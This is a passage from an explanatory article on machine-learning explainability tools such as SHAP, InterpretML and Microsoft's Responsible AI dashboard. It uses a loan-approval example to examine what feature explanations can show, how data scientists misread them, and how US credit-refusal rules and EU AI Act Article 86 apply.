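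Different methods also give different answers in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had met the problem in their daily work, and there seemed to be no principled way to resolve it. This makes Microsoft's advice to compare several methods less useful for judging how far to trust them. A comparison can show the bank that an explanation depends on the method, but the bank still has to decide which explanation to put in a refusal letter. Some disagreement is harmless, since SHAP and permutation importance measure different things, but it is more worrying when two methods are meant to answer the same question.

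*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Dickerson and colleagues, 2023) proposes training the model so that explainers agree, with a setting that controls how much they agree. This could help if it leads to a simpler model. But once the bank has trained for agreement, it can't treat that agreement as independent evidence that the explanations are right. The approach also requires control over training, and a bank with that control could train an EBM instead.

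### From azureml-explain-model to the dashboard

Microsoft has reorganised this software several times. In September 2019 its staff taught seminars at the University of California, Berkeley, using the azureml.explain.model package. Microsoft's account of the seminars includes TabularExplainer, MimicExplainer, permutation importance and scoring explainers, so the methods are older than the current packages. The interpret-community repository dates from 25 September 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Interpret Community SDK*. PyPI's entry for azureml-explain-model now directs users to azureml-interpret and interpret-community.

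In her 2021 post for Microsoft, *Enabling responsible AI development with new open source capabilities*, Sameki described InterpretML as one of three toolkits that the company had introduced in May 2020, both as open source and inside Azure Machine Learning, along with Fairlearn and the privacy toolkit SmartNoise. Azure still offered explanations and fairness measures separately. The dashboard, described in its preview notes (reproduced on Ecosyste.ms) as "a single pane of glass", then combined them with error analysis.

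Microsoft no longer supports the older route, which uses the azureml-interpret package. The package belongs to version 1 of Azure's Python software development kit (SDK), which Microsoft deprecated on 31 March 2025 and planned to stop supporting on 30 June 2026. *Azure ML*, a help page from the business-software company Board, confirms that support ended on that date and gives this as the reason Board withdrew its own Azure feature. Existing workflows continue to run, but Microsoft warns of security risks and of changes that could break them. A bank with a scoring explainer in service faces these risks, but it could call interpret-community directly from its own scoring script, since the explainers don't need Azure to run.

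The dashboard belongs to version 2 and so remains supported, but its explanations depend on interpret-community, which has had little recent attention. DepScope's *interpret-community*, an undated package listing, shows version 0.32.0, released on 7 February 2025, as the latest. It also shows about 15,000 downloads a week and a single maintainer. Good First Issue's *microsoft/responsible-ai-toolbox* gives the same date for the last change to the dashboard's open-source code. It is unclear whether anyone has worked on interpret-community since SDK v1 lost support. InterpretML's core package, which contains the EBM, has had more recent releases, with piwheels' *interpret-core* listing 16 between March 2025 and March 2026.

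## A loan model and what its explanations can prove

In March 2021 Sameki and a Microsoft colleague who signs as Minsoo published a worked example of the tools, *Model understanding with Azure Machine Learning* (Minsoo and Sameki, 2021). They train a model to predict who will repay a loan and assume that a lender follows its predictions. They measure a gap between men and women on the fairness dashboard, look for its source on the interpretability dashboard, and use Fairlearn to close it.

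According to a footnote in the article, the data comes from a 1994 US Census Bureau database. It contains no loan applicants, so readers have to imagine that one column records repayment. The records are almost certainly the Adult Income dataset, where that column shows whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The data is fine for demonstrating software, but it can't show whether women repay their loans.

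The fairness dashboard shows a gap of 18.3 percentage points between men and women in selection rate, the share of people the model would approve. The article describes this as "18.3% more males" qualifying, which understates the gap. If the model approved 10% of women, for example, it would approve 28.3% of men, nearly three times the rate.

Minsoo and Sameki compare the two groups on the interpretability dashboard. The men's recorded outcomes are split fairly evenly between approval and rejection, while the women's lean heavily towards rejection. They say this explains how the model could have learned to associate women with rejection. That's possible, but the imbalance alone doesn't force a model to use sex. If the women earned less only because they worked fewer hours, a model could make the same predictions from the hours column.

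In the global explanation for the women, sex is the second most important feature. It also ranks second in the local explanation for one woman just at the threshold, whom the model rejects. When Minsoo and Sameki use the dashboard's what-if tool to change only her sex to male, the model approves her.

This last test is the best evidence in the article. It runs the model on two records that differ in one field and gets two different decisions, so it needs neither SHAP nor a surrogate. It proves that the model uses sex for this woman's profile, but not how many other women would get a different decision, because she was at the threshold, where a small change in score is enough. Later reviewers might be unable to repeat the test. According to Microsoft's guide to the older Azure tools, the copy of the dashboard in Azure's web studio has no what-if function, because no computer there is available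 to run the model.

### The claim about men

Minsoo and Sameki conclude from the charts that the model "does not look at the feature 'Sex' for males". Their own what-if test contradicts this. Call the rest of the woman's record x. The test found that

f(x, female) = reject and f(x, male) = approve.

In the second result, the model approves a man. Changing his entry back to female makes the model reject him, so his approval and the woman's rejection both depend on the applicant's sex.

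The choice of comparison group could explain how a chart gave the opposite impression. Suppose a simple points model deducts 12 points from women and none from men, and a third of the background sample are women. The average deduction is 4 points, so sex has a SHAP value of −8 for each woman and +4 for each man. On a chart of contributions towards rejection, only the women would be above zero, and a reader could mistake the men's advantage for no effect. If the background sample contained only men, each man's SHAP value for sex would be zero, although the model would still deduct 12 points if his entry were changed to female.

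An analyst can check without a chart whether the model uses sex, by changing every man's entry to female and counting the decisions that change. If 60 men in 1,000 lose their loans, the model uses sex in at least those 60 decisions. It might use sex for other men too, if their scores changed without crossing the threshold.

### Closing the gap

After mitigation, the gap in selection rates is 0.412%. Here the article gives the starting gap as 18.8% instead of 18.3%, without explanation, but the fall is about 98% either way. The mitigation reduced accuracy, since the original model was the most accurate in the comparison, but the article doesn't report by how much.

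Fairlearn's GridSearch method can close such a gap by giving the training records new weights and retraining the model, usually 10 to 20 times. The user then picks one of the resulting models. Another method, ThresholdOptimizer, keeps the original model and sets a separate pass mark for each group. Suppose the bank with the points table sets its pass mark at 40 for men and 35 for women, and this closes the gap by approving 30% of each. The woman who scored 35 gets her loan, but a man with an identical record is refused.

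A model can therefore select men and women at equal rates and still make decisions that depend on sex. Minsoo and Sameki cite the smaller gap and a more even spread of predictions for women in support of their mitigated model, but they don't report repeating the what-if test on the woman the first model rejected. That test would have shown whether her sex still determined the result.

### What the model uses and what causes repayment

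Microsoft's guide warns that the dashboard's explanations involve many approximations and "are not the 'cause' of predictions". It advises against making real-life decisions based on what-if changes and describes the tool as mainly for understanding and debugging a model.

The warning is sound for SHAP values and surrogates, but it doesn't quite fit the what-if test, because changing the sex field did cause the model's prediction to change. The test can't establish how a change would affect anything outside the model. Microsoft explains this more clearly in its documentation on causal inference, which says predictive models offer "little support" for estimating what happens when someone intervenes. The Responsible AI dashboard has a separate component for estimating those effects.

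In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere, SHAP creator Scott Lundberg and colleagues simulated customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so they knew the true effect of every feature. SHAP correctly showed that the model predicted more renewals among customers who reported more bugs, but reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one made renewal less likely. The pattern arose because customers who needed the product used it more, and so met and reported more bugs. An engineer would reject the idea of adding bugs to keep customers, but the SHAP chart also showed a benefit from advertising, which had no effect either, and a manager could easily have believed that and increased the advertising budget.

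A more readable model wouldn't have prevented this. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated hospital patients and trained a model that predicted kidney disease well, with an AUROC of 0.80. The model's most important feature was an insulin prescription, which didn't cause the disease. Diabetes caused both the prescriptions and the disease, but the model's data had no column for diabetes. Carriero and colleagues point out that the same problem affects models that are transparent by design, so an EBM would have drawn an accurate curve for insulin and still left a doctor thinking that insulin causes kidney disease.

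This distinction can also matter to credit applicants. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, separate the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The bank can answer the first from its model. The second is about the applicant's finances and likely behaviour, and the bank may not be able to answer it from a model that predicts well using stand-ins for the real causes.

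Even advice about the model alone can fail when someone follows it. The woman who scored 35 would reach 40 with an income of $58,000 if nothing else changed. Suppose she gets that income by moving to a new employer. Her debt payments fall from 40% of her income to about 33%, which helps, but her years in the job fall from four to zero. Her new score is about 50 + 29 − 26.5 + 0 − 15 = 37.5, and the bank turns her down again. If her old employer had raised her pay to $58,000 instead, she would have scored 45.5 and passed.

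### How data scientists read the charts

Minsoo and Sameki knew these tools well but still misread what the tools showed about men. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how well other data scientists use such tools, also with the 1994 census records. The team included Nori, Jenkins and Caruana from InterpretML.

The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then built similar problems into the data and observed 11 people at a large technology company as they examined a model. Six people used one of InterpretML's additive models, and five used SHAP charts of a LightGBM model. In one test, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which produced a spike in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 showed any suspicion. One who noticed the spike said, "Not sure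 why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that the same kind of government job appeared under three names. Yet on average, the participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

This weakens the case for explanations as a debugging tool but doesn't defeat it. The charts did show the spike, but someone has to find it strange and check the records.

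Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Each saw one of the two tools, with either the real charts or manipulated ones in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names to make the least important features look the most important. People who saw the manipulated charts had less confidence in the model, but they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable and rated the model about as ready to deploy. Roughly two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score on a local explanation represented, and only 1.9% could do so for a global explanation.

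InterpretML's users read the charts more accurately than SHAP's users did, with less mental effort, and those who saw manipulated charts were more sceptical of the model. This counts in favour of additive models, but each tool came with its own model and chart style, so the study can't show whether the method or the chart design made the difference. People over-trusted both tools. Those with more experience of machine learning read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model, which is a good reason to have an experienced reviewer.

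One participant concluded from the most important features in the real SHAP charts that the model wasn't much affected by "ethnicity or gender bias". A ranking can't establish that, because sex can affect predictions through other columns. Some participants expected the tools to check for social bias automatically. A bank that shared this belief might think that producing a chart completed its legal checks.

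### The airline and its regulatory requirements

Sameki's white paper listed compliance among the uses of interpretability, and the 2021 article gives an example. According to the article, Scandinavian Airlines used explanations to identify fraud in its EuroBonus loyalty programme, and these "assisted with meeting regulatory requirements". The article doesn't name a regulation or say how much the explanations helped. For the consultancy Ernst & Young, it reports that the accuracy gap between men and women on mortgage decisions fell from 7% to under 0.5%, but that result came from the fairness tools.

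The sentence about the airline seems to come from a customer story that Microsoft (2020) published ten months earlier. In that story, the airline's data scientists "can produce explanations" that assist with regulatory requirements. The later article has "produced" instead, so it reports as done what the customer story described as possible. The customer story does include evidence of other benefits, since the airline cut its model from 54 features to 31 without losing accuracy, and a person still makes the final decision before the airline accuses a customer of fraud. Neither fact shows that the airline met a legal requirement.

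### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders must tell people why they refused them credit. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) uses to implement it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on the duty, the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must give the principal reasons, and more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "missed payments" would be enough. But it can't just tell her that her score was too low, according to the regulation's text in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

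The commentary also accepts two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. For the woman who scored 35, the two comparisons put the missed payment and the debt ratio in opposite orders, but a letter that gives two reasons would contain the same two either way.

For a points table, SHAP reproduces these calculations exactly if the bank chooses the matching background sample. The rules are harder to apply to a black box. The CFPB also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar", but both of its example methods need a separate score for each factor, and a model made of hundreds of interacting trees has no such scores. A bank using such a model would have to argue that SHAP's way of dividing the prediction is close enough to a calculation that nobody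 can perform on that model. The surrogate behind the dashboard adds another risk, because the chart describes a copy of the bank's model and the law concerns the factors in the model itself.

Minsoo and Sameki's rejected woman shows why an accurate reason doesn't make a refusal lawful. Sex was the second most important feature in her result, so it would probably count as a principal reason, which a US lender can't leave out. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits sex discrimination, so a letter giving sex as a reason would be evidence against the lender. Martens and colleagues describe the temptation for a bank to tell her, truthfully, that a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan would have changed the result, while withholding the fact that being male would have changed it too.

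In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on complex algorithms. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* explains that lenders had to give specific reasons even if their model was too complex for them to identify those reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, but the withdrawal left the duty in place. In August 2026 the commentary still contained the requirements above, with no exception for complicated models.

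The law on discrimination has changed more. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a rule effective 21 July 2026 removes from Regulation B the theory of "disparate impact", under which a policy can be discriminatory because of its unequal results even if it treats everyone alike. The firm notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) points out that lenders can still be liable for unequal results under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

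Under the revised rule, the 18.3% gap in Minsoo and Sameki's example is weaker evidence than the what-if test, which shows the model treating two otherwise identical people differently because of sex. The change also makes one of Fairlearn's remedies look risky. A lender that closes the gap by setting separate pass marks for men and women may break the law, which still prohibits treating applicants differently because of sex.

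### Article 86 in the European Union

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to ask for an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk AI system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

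It is less clear when a refused borrower can use Article 86. The remaining parts of the Act that lawmakers hadn't postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the postponements, did not change Article 86, so the article should already apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the same regulation delays the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk. For credit assessment, that chapter now applies from 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms. A bank could argue that until then its loan model isn't legally a high-risk system and that it owes no explanation under Article 86.

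Except for systems intended for public authorities, the amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the deadline only if their design later changes significantly. A private bank that keeps its old model could therefore argue, even years after the deadline, that Article 86 does not apply.

Where the right does apply, a SHAP chart covers only part of it. The chart can help the bank identify which features mattered, though Martens and colleagues use a SHAP explanation given to a lay applicant as their example of an incoherent explanation. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC calls for explanations that let people recognise a violation of their rights and challenge the decision, including details of the personal data used. That is a campaign group's reading of the law, and courts could adopt a narrower one. But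 Article 86 explicitly requires an explanation of the system's role. If a loan officer saw the score of 35 and could have overruled it, the bank has to explain how the officer used it, so it will need records of the officer's decision as well as the model's output.
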